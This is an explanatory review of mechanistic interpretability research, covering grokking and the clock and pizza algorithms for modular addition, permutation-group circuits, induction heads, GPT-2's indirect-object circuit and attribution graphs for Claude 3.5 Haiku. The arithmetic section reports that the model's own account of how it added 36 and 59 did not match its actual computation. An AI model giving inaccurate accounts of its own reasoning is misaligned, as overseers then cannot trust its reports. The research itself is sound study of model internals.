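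The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the other 70%. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues, who first reported this kind of delayed jump in 2022, called it grokking. Training accuracy had been perfect for thousands of passes before the jump, so it did not show what was changing.

### Addition as rotation

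The trained network turns numbers into angles. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, it places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$. The point's coordinates are $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Sums that differ by 113 have angles that differ by $k$ full turns, so they land on the same point, and the wrap-around needs no separate step.

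The embedding matrix $W_E$, which turns tokens into vectors, stores these coordinates. The attention and MLP layers then multiply them to get the coordinates of the summed angle:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The output weights compare this angle with the angle of every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

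This score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. With a modulus of 5 and $k=1$, each number is 72 degrees further round the circle than the last. The angles for 3 and 4 are 216 and 288 degrees. They add up to 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the angle for 2.

| Step | Weights | Result for 3 + 4 modulo 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Place both numbers on the circle | Embedding matrix $W_E$ | (−0.81, −0.59) for 3 and (0.31, −0.95) for 4 |
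| Add the angles by multiplying coordinates | Attention heads' matrices and the MLP's input matrix $W_{in}$ | (−0.81, 0.59), the point for 2 |
| Compare the sum with every answer | MLP's output matrix $W_{out}$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ | 1 for $c=2$, about 0.31 for $c=1$ and 3, about −0.81 for $c=0$ and 4 |

The multiplication is the awkward part, because a weight matrix only multiplies activations by constants. An attention head can multiply two activations, since the share of attention it gives to each position depends on the input. In this network, the share that a head gives to $a$ rather than $b$ is close to

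$$\tfrac12 + \alpha(\cos wa - \cos wb) + \beta(\sin wa - \sin wb)$$

for some constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The head multiplies this by vectors that also contain sines and cosines, so its output contains their products. Two of the four heads do this, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have nearly opposite attention patterns and together just pass on a larger copy of the embeddings. The ReLU neurons presumably supply the remaining products. Squaring $u+v$ gives a term in $uv$, and a ReLU, which also bends its input, gives a cruder version of the same thing.

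A single frequency would be enough to give the right answer the highest score, but the margin would be small. At $k=14$, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because $14 \times 8 = 112$ and a full turn is 113. At $k=35$, that wrong answer scores −0.990. Frequency 35 barely separates the right answer from one that is wrong by 16, which scores 0.96, but at frequency 52 that answer's score is negative. The network adds up the scores for 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would get 5 and an answer wrong by 8 would get about 1.4.

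### The evidence in the weights and from ablation

A Fourier transform rewrites a function of the input number as a sum of waves, here with 56 possible frequencies. A network that stored answers without any system would probably need most of them. This network's embedding matrix has only six to any significant degree, and later parts of the network use five of those. The combined output matrix $W_UW_{out}$, which maps neuron activations to scores, is also much simpler than it has to be. It is almost exactly a sum of ten rank-one matrices, one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm.

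The write directions of these pieces hold $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ for each candidate answer. If the algorithm is right, their read directions should pick up $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ from the neurons, and they do, with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a formula with sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of all 433 with the formula's values, the loss rose by only 3%.

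They also deleted frequencies from the output scores. Deleting any one of the five made the loss much worse, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest seems to have been noise. In another test, they removed the part of the neurons' activations along the ten read directions. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss from giving all 113 answers equal probability (about 4.73). By contrast, in a similar test, Llama 3.1-8B could add almost as well without its supposed carry variable.

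The account leaves out 79 neurons and about 5% of the variance in the scores. Four more training runs from different random starts produced the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed.

### How the algorithm forms during training

After identifying the final frequencies, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to find when the algorithm appeared during training. Restricted loss is calculated with only the five frequencies kept in the scores, so it falls once the rotation algorithm works, even if memorised answers still interfere with the network's output. Excluded loss is calculated on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to rely on the rotation algorithm.

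For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training data, and the excluded loss fell along with the training loss. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. From 9,400 to 14,000, the weights shrank sharply and the test loss dropped. The algorithm had therefore formed well before test accuracy jumped, and the jump came when weight decay removed the memorised answers that were interfering with it. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never grokked. With enough training data, the training and test losses fell together.

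Researchers can compute these measures only after training, because they depend on which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

### Clock or pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change to the architecture seemed to produce a different algorithm. They trained networks on addition modulo 59. Some were standard transformers, and others had constant attention, so their heads could not multiply anything. They named the rotation algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza.

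The pizza algorithm places the numbers on the same kind of circle but then takes the average of the two points, which is

$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The sum $a+b$ determines which line through the centre the average lies on, and the difference $a-b$ determines how far out it is. Modulo 5, the average for 3 + 4 lies at 252 degrees and the average for 1 + 1 at 72 degrees, on exactly the opposite side of the centre. Both sums are 2, so the network has to treat opposite points alike. Absolute values do this, and two ReLU neurons can compute one, because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. The approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$ then doubles the angle, and the score comes out as

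$$\big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The two algorithms differ in the factor at the front. The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2, while the pizza gives it 1, 0.81 and 0.31. If two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, their average is close to the centre and all the scores are close to zero, so the network needs other frequencies to get those pairs right. When Zhong and colleagues left the constant-attention network with only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%.

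With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in that network's scores and the clock formula about 75%. If nobody had thought of the pizza formula, researchers could easily have taken the 75% fit as support for the clock. This is a reason to be careful with good fits in general, including those for the clock.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of the attention and the width of the network. Networks with stronger attention were more likely to learn the clock, wider networks needed stronger attention to do so, and some networks seemed to mix the two algorithms. Many networks did something else. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% among those with two to four layers. The threshold for counting as circular was strict, but some of the rest had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated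 curves. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later work.

### One algorithm or several

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm after all. They took all the neurons that share a frequency and studied their inputs together, before the ReLU. Each neuron's input is roughly a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$:

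$$\cos(wa + \phi) + \cos(wb + \phi').$$

If $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are equal for every neuron in the group, the neurons' inputs depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle, which is the first step of the pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance in a group's inputs, and the inputs formed the disc expected from the pizza algorithm. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

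This is hard to reconcile with the products that Nanda and colleagues found in two attention heads, although those heads belonged to a different network. Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. Nanda and colleagues fitted their formula to the neurons' activations, and a ReLU adds product terms even if its input has none, so their fits could be right even if they are wrong about where the network multiplies.

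McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a more abstract description that covers both algorithms. It draws on the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that a whole number below 91 is determined by its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. For example, the numbers below 91 with remainder 3 on division by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, those with remainder 10 on division by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors like this, so the neurons at each frequency instead respond to a set of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and the right answer is the one number common to all the sets.

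The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks $m$ frequencies at random from those available for a modulus $n$, the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, whenever

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For $n = 113$, a network needs four frequencies to have an even chance of a margin of one tenth ($\rho = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$). The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained used three to five. The number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of $n$, and McCracken and colleagues found the same logarithmic growth in trained networks over a wide range of moduli.

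Whether all these networks learned one algorithm depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers. McCracken and colleagues compare the case to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer implements it with a linked list or a queue. The comparison seems reasonable, but the abstract version predicts less about any one network. For instance, unlike the pizza formula, it doesn't predict which pairs of numbers will get low scores. The abstract version also looks much like the partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models. At this level of description, the clean algorithm and the bag of heuristics may differ mainly in how regular the rules are.

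*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) offers a possible reason why circles keep turning up by deriving them from the task. If a network has learned that neither the order nor the grouping of numbers affects their sum, its embeddings should lie along a closed helix, which combines circles at several frequencies. The derivation assumes that the network has learned these properties and does not explain how it learns them during training.

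### Two readings of the same permutation networks

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. A harder example is $S_5$, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the usual task, in which a network trains on 40% of the 14,400 pairs and has to predict the results for the other 8,640. Every rearrangement appears in training, so the network has already seen both elements of each test pair, but not in that combination.

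Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that networks with one hidden layer compose two rearrangements $a$ and $b$ by multiplying matrices. Each rearrangement $a$ can be assigned a matrix $\rho(a)$ so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the embeddings look up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, the ReLU layer multiplies them, and the output weights score each candidate answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is largest when $c = ab$. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the clock is a special case of this method.

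The evidence resembled that for modular addition. In the main network, the traces for two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and using only those traces lowered the test loss by 70%. The embedding matrices had rank 17 out of a possible 120, as the theory predicts for the same two sets.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same architecture on the same task and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case in which the matrices are single numbers. In their account, neurons check simple facts about the combined rearrangement, such as whether it moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The first rearrangement moves that object to some intermediate place, and the second moves the object in some place to place 1. If the two places are the same, the answer is yes. A neuron can test this by adding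 two numbers:

| Intermediate place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input if the first rearrangement moves the object there | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Input if the second moves an object from there to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The inputs cancel exactly when the places match. There are 25 facts of this kind, one for each pair of places, and together they identify the rearrangement. The rearrangements for which such a fact holds form a coset, hence the title. The networks also use other subgroups of $S_5$ in a similar way.

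Because of the ReLU, a neuron can't detect a mismatch that gives a negative sum, so another neuron with the opposite signs has to detect it. Replacing every ReLU with an absolute value should therefore improve the network, even though it wasn't trained that way. Stander and colleagues tried this on 128 networks. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to less than $10^{-12}$. Reversing the sign of both inputs made no difference, as their account predicts, while reversing only one reduced accuracy to 0%. These results are better evidence than another good fit would be, because an account based on matrix multiplication gives no reason to expect the improvement.

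For one of the two sets of matrices that Chughtai and colleagues identified, the trace of $\rho(abc^{-1})$ equals the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ move to the same place, minus 1. A network that multiplies matrices would therefore give the same scores as one that counts these objects, so the scores alone could not have shown which method the network used.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. The matrices act on four-dimensional vectors, including five evenly spaced ones that they only swap among themselves, as a rearrangement swaps five objects. A neuron's two inputs are the positions of two of these vectors along a fixed direction, one of them negated, so they cancel if the vectors are the same. The five positions could be 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, for example. Chughtai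 and colleagues were right that these matrices matter, and Stander and colleagues were right about the cancellation, but neither account explained the whole network. Wu and colleagues turned their account into a proof that guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, but could get no useful guarantee from the earlier accounts. Their explanation of the other 55% may be incomplete.

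### From single cases to program synthesis

Cases like these have encouraged the much broader hypothesis that deep learning works because it is a tractable form of program synthesis, a search for a simple program that explains the data. Several groups of researchers seem to have reached this hypothesis independently. Ray Solomonoff described the ideal version of such a search in the 1960s. His learner considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones, which no computer can do. According to the hypothesis, gradient descent finds similar programs by a completely different method.

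A program here means a composition of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. Without this limit, a program could be a single lookup table over all the inputs. Small pieces are enough to build any computation on a fixed number of bits, since Boolean circuits can do so with gates that take two or three inputs each.

The main theoretical argument starts from the universal approximation theorem. A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, given enough neurons, but the number needed can be astronomical. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that any continuous method for approximating all functions of $d$ variables with smoothness $r$, to within an error $\varepsilon$, needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/r}$ parameters. With $r = 2$ and an error of 0.1, this is about $10^{10}$ parameters for 20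 variables and $10^{20}$ for 40. An image has millions of variables. Since networks do learn to classify images, the functions they learn must belong to a very special subset, and proponents of the hypothesis think these functions are special because they break down into steps.

Depth separation results offer some support, because they identify functions that deep networks can represent cheaply and shallow ones cannot. Consider a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Two ReLU neurons can compute it:

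$$T(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12).$$

Applying $T$ to its own output gives two peaks, and each further application doubles the number of peaks. Ten layers of two neurons each produce a zigzag with 1,024 straight segments. A network with one hidden layer gains at most one segment per neuron, so it needs at least 1,023 neurons to do the same. Most functions in these results are similarly computed step by step.

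These theorems establish what networks can represent, but not what training finds. They also concern functions that mathematicians constructed for the proofs. Real-world functions could be special for some other reason, for example because images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels allows. The evidence that networks learn programs, beyond needing structure, comes mostly from cases in which someone has found the program.

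The hypothesis also needs an account of simplicity that applies to weights. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) offers one for modular addition. It compares a lookup table that stores separate scores for every pair with a shared rule whose scores depend only on $c - a - b$, where both are set to give exactly the same outputs. For a modulus $p$, small changes to the table's parameters can alter the outputs in $p^2(p-1)$ independent ways, compared with $p-1$ for the shared rule. For $p = 113$, the counts are 1,430,128 and 112. The two solutions therefore sit at very different places in parameter space, and this might be how training comes to produce one rather than the other.

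Programs are discrete, however, while weights change continuously, and nobody has a good definition of the point at which one program becomes another. This is already a practical difficulty in small networks. Halfway through training, the network that Nanda and colleagues studied contained both memorised answers and a working rotation algorithm, and some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained used something between the clock and pizza algorithms.

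### Exceptions or the rule

Supporters of the hypothesis concede that clean, complete results like the one for modular addition are rare and could be exceptions. They reply that such networks are exceptional only in being easy to interpret, because strong weight decay and a single layer force the program into a simple form. They draw an analogy to Jonas and Kording (2017), who applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the microprocessor that ran early Atari games. One method was to disable transistors one at a time and see which games stopped working. Some transistors were necessary for one game but not for others. This revealed very little about how the chip runs any game, and nobody could have found the programs it was executing by asking what each transistor was for.

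The analogy shows why we shouldn't conclude that a network has no program just because its neurons look messy. It also shows a limit of ablation, since breaking a part and losing a behaviour does not reveal what the part does. But it is not evidence that a network has a program. We know that the chip executes programs because engineers designed it to, whereas we are still trying to find out whether a neural network does. A brain, a weather system or a collection of unrelated heuristics might look just as messy under the same methods.

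*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime had appeared to use nearly all frequencies because earlier studies used the wrong Fourier transform. Those studies had suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying numbers means adding exponents. Modulo 5, the powers of 2, starting from $2^0$, are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so 3 times 4 is $2^3 \times 2^2 = 2^5$. The powers repeat after four steps, so $2^5$ equals $2^1$, which is 2. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 has only a few frequencies in its embeddings, and its neurons fall into clear groups by frequency.

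Sutter and colleagues' findings about flexible maps give some reason to distrust new coordinates that make a network look simpler. That reason is weaker here, because the reordering comes from number theory and nobody fitted it to the network. But it depends on knowing the mathematics of the task in advance. Stander and colleagues had the same advantage with permutations, along with a small network and the ability to test every input, and they still found it very hard to be confident of their conclusions. Nobody has a comparable theory for most of what a language model does.

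## Interventions on the activations of pretrained models

Researchers can experiment on a language model's activations without a theory of the task. They choose a behaviour and a set of candidate units, such as attention heads, MLP layers or neurons. They then replace or remove the activations of one unit at a time and use the effect on the output to infer which step the unit performs.

The most common form, activation patching, is an interchange intervention on a whole unit. Suppose a model completes "36 + 59 =" with 95 and "21 + 59 =" with 80. The researcher runs the second prompt but replaces one unit's activation with the one it had on the first prompt. If the score for 95 rises, the unit carries information about the first addend or about something computed from it. Repeating this for every layer and token position shows which positions carry that information at each layer.

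A unit can affect the output directly, by adding to the residual stream, or indirectly, by changing what later units compute. Path patching separates these effects by sending the replaced activation only to chosen later units, while the others receive the original.

Ablating a unit means replacing its output, and the researcher has to choose the replacement. Zero is the obvious choice, but it may be far from any value the unit normally has, and later layers may depend on the unit's average output. Mean ablation uses that average instead. This removes the variation between prompts and keeps what is constant across them, so the result depends on which prompts go into the average.

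These tests show that a unit matters and which inputs it is sensitive to, but not what operation it performs. Researchers therefore combine them with other evidence, such as where a head attends or what its weights do to a particular token.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the head raises the score for "Sally". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found such heads in 2021 in transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers, and worked out the mechanism from the weights:

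1. In an earlier layer, a head at "Sally" attends to the token before it and copies information about "Aunt" into the residual stream at "Sally".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Aunt" forms a query that matches this copied information, so it attends to "Sally".
3. Its value and output matrices copy "Sally" to the current position, which raises the score for "Sally" as the next token.

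The same weights work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. The mechanism is therefore a small algorithm, unlike a table of common word pairs, which would need an entry for each pair.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They used "in-context learning" to mean that models predict tokens late in a text better than early ones, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 500th token and the 50th. They studied 34 transformers and identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens.

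In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of information) between roughly the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither change. Over this period, the models' predictions for the opening of *Harry Potter* got better at the end of "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and an induction head would predict it again.

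Timing alone can't establish the cause, since some broader ability to combine layers may have appeared at the same time and produced both changes. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

Training sets $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing share between 0 and 1. This mixing does the job of the first head in the pair, so an induction head needs only one layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models and described the evidence for those models as correlational.

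In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing every induction head reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on synthetic sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The synthetic sequences are simpler than ordinary text, where other mechanisms might contribute more.

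### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a longer chain of heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. It can do this by finding the names, discarding any that appear twice and outputting the one that remains. The model scored the indirect object above the repeated name on 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference in score was 3.56.

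Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Using path patching, they found three heads with a strong direct effect in favour of the right name, and called them name movers. On average, these heads gave 0.59 of their attention to "Mary". To test whether the heads copy names, they passed the residual stream at a name through each head's value and output matrices and looked at which tokens the result favoured. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

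The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary". Path patching into their queries found four earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John"). Without the information from these heads, the name movers attended more to "John". The S-inhibition heads in turn depend on heads that detect the repeated name. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, which act in roughly this order:

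| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The token after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" from the token before |
| Duplicate token heads and induction heads | The second "John" | Signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | The last token | Read this signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
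| Name movers | The last token | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | The last token | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name movers | The last token | Take over much of the copying if the name movers are missing |

The signal mostly encodes a position. When Wang and colleagues altered the position information in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads, the margin fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The induction heads therefore mainly help to locate the first "John" in this task. On repeated text the same heads predict the next token, so a label based on one behaviour can be misleading about what a head does in another.

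### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. Let $M$ be the whole model, and let $F(C)$ be the average margin when the heads in circuit $C$ work normally and all other heads have their average activation.

Faithfulness requires $|F(M)-F(C)|$ to be small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the margin. But a smaller circuit without the negative and backup name movers did better on this test, with a difference of 0.1, even though those heads affect the output.

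If a model contains two copies of a mechanism, a circuit with only one of them can still be faithful. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar after the same heads are removed from both: for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit,

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. There are too many sets to try them all. The differences were small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. A search that added heads one at a time to make the difference as large as possible found sets where it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. So there are conditions in which the circuit behaves nothing like the model.

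Minimality requires every head to contribute something. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal makes that head's contribution visible. Every head met this requirement, although some changed the margin by only about 1%.

All three tests leave the MLP layers intact. The model could do the task without any one of them except the first, but not without all the later ones, so the circuit omits something necessary. It did predict a failure, though. If the model finds the right name by discarding repeated ones, mentioning Mary twice should confuse it. Adding "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence raised the share of cases in which "John" won from 0.7% to 23.4%, while repeating John's name instead gave 0.4%. (Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this attack without knowing the circuit.)

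Later work changed the interpretation of some heads. Wang and colleagues had not expected the backup name movers, which they discovered when removing all three name movers reduced the margin by only 5%. They suspected the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall and colleagues found that one of the negative name movers has a more general function, which is to lower the score of any token that earlier layers predict and that already occurs in the text. This also explains some of the compensation, because the head has less to suppress when the name movers are removed.

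Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. This is lower than the earlier 99.3%, probably because the earlier figure only compares the two names, and some other word can still have the highest score.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Whole heads and MLP layers do many unrelated things on different inputs, and single neurons often respond to several properties of the input. Researchers can instead train a substitute with more readable units, such as a transcoder, which learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its units, called features, have read and write directions like neurons, but there are many more of them, and a penalty during training keeps most of them at zero on any one input.

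Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can write to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features' activations and the imitation of the MLP output are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}.$$

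JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat y^{\ell}$ and the real output, plus the penalty on active features.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features. On average, 235 were active at each token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For a smaller 18-layer model, the error was 11.5%. When the transcoder replaced every MLP layer in the smaller model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts. (These excluded easy cases, in which the original model was right and at least 80% confident.)

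A substitute that disagrees with the model half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular output. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an error term wherever the substitute differs from the model. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at the model's values. The substitute's output then matches the model's exactly, but only because the error terms correct the differences.

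With these values fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. Feature $s$ contributes

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

to feature $t$, where $a_s$ is its activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection for that prompt. An attribution graph draws these contributions as arrows. It can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so an algorithm removes the weaker nodes and connections. With the default settings, this leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

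The graph describes the substitute model, so the paths it shows need to be tested in the original. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that a representation of the state affects the answer, but it doesn't show how the weights map the state to its capital.

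### Adding 36 and 59, path by path

Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph for 36 + 59 has several parallel paths that together lead to 95. In simplified form, they are:

| Path | Information about the numbers | Combination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | The sum ends in 5 |
| Rough size | One number is near 36 and the other near 60 | A feature for "near 36 plus near 60" | The sum is near 92 |

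Other features have intermediate precision. Near the output, features for sums that end in 95 combine the two kinds of result. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the model can get the right answer without a separate step that carries a 1. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Models learn to imitate explanations in their training text, and these may not match the model's own computation.

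The features in the middle column work like entries in an addition table. They are necessary because a single feature can't recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a contribution from each number plus a constant, $p(a,b)=u(a)+v(b)+c$, and therefore

$$p(1,4)+p(2,3)=p(1,3)+p(2,4).$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The feature's inputs for these two pairs add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature for one particular combination of digits avoids this problem, and a later layer can collect all the combinations that give the same sum.

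Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by reversing the sign of groups of features. Reversing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit path and left the other mostly intact, which is evidence that the two are separate. The wrong answers are harder to explain. With "ends in 6" reversed, the model output 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the remaining 9 had counted twice. Reversing "ends in 9" doesn't fit this explanation, because it gave 91, and 6 + 6 ends in 2.

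The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active outside plain arithmetic. In one passage, the model had to predict the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and should have ended 38 or 39 minutes later. At least part of this procedure therefore works across very different kinds of text, as we would expect of a reusable step in an algorithm.

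### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one example graph, 61% of the total influence on the output could be traced from the input tokens through features, and the rest started at error terms, which nobody can interpret. The same graph scored 80% on a more lenient measure that gives credit for partial explanations.

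The graphs predict the effects of interventions to some degree. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature on the second. One layer after a change, the effects in the substitute and the original model pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The substitute became less accurate over later layers, especially in the sizes of the effects. The tests in the case studies are also fairly coarse, because Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

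The largest gap in the graphs is that they take as given where each attention head attends, and include only what it moves between positions. For a passage about Aunt Sally that ends in "Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output "Sally". It leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is the essential step in induction. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

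Lindsey, Ameisen and other researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since jointly replicated and extended the method. This makes it less likely that the graphs depend on one laboratory's software, but a replication that uses the same kind of substitute can share the original's errors.

### Heuristics or a helix

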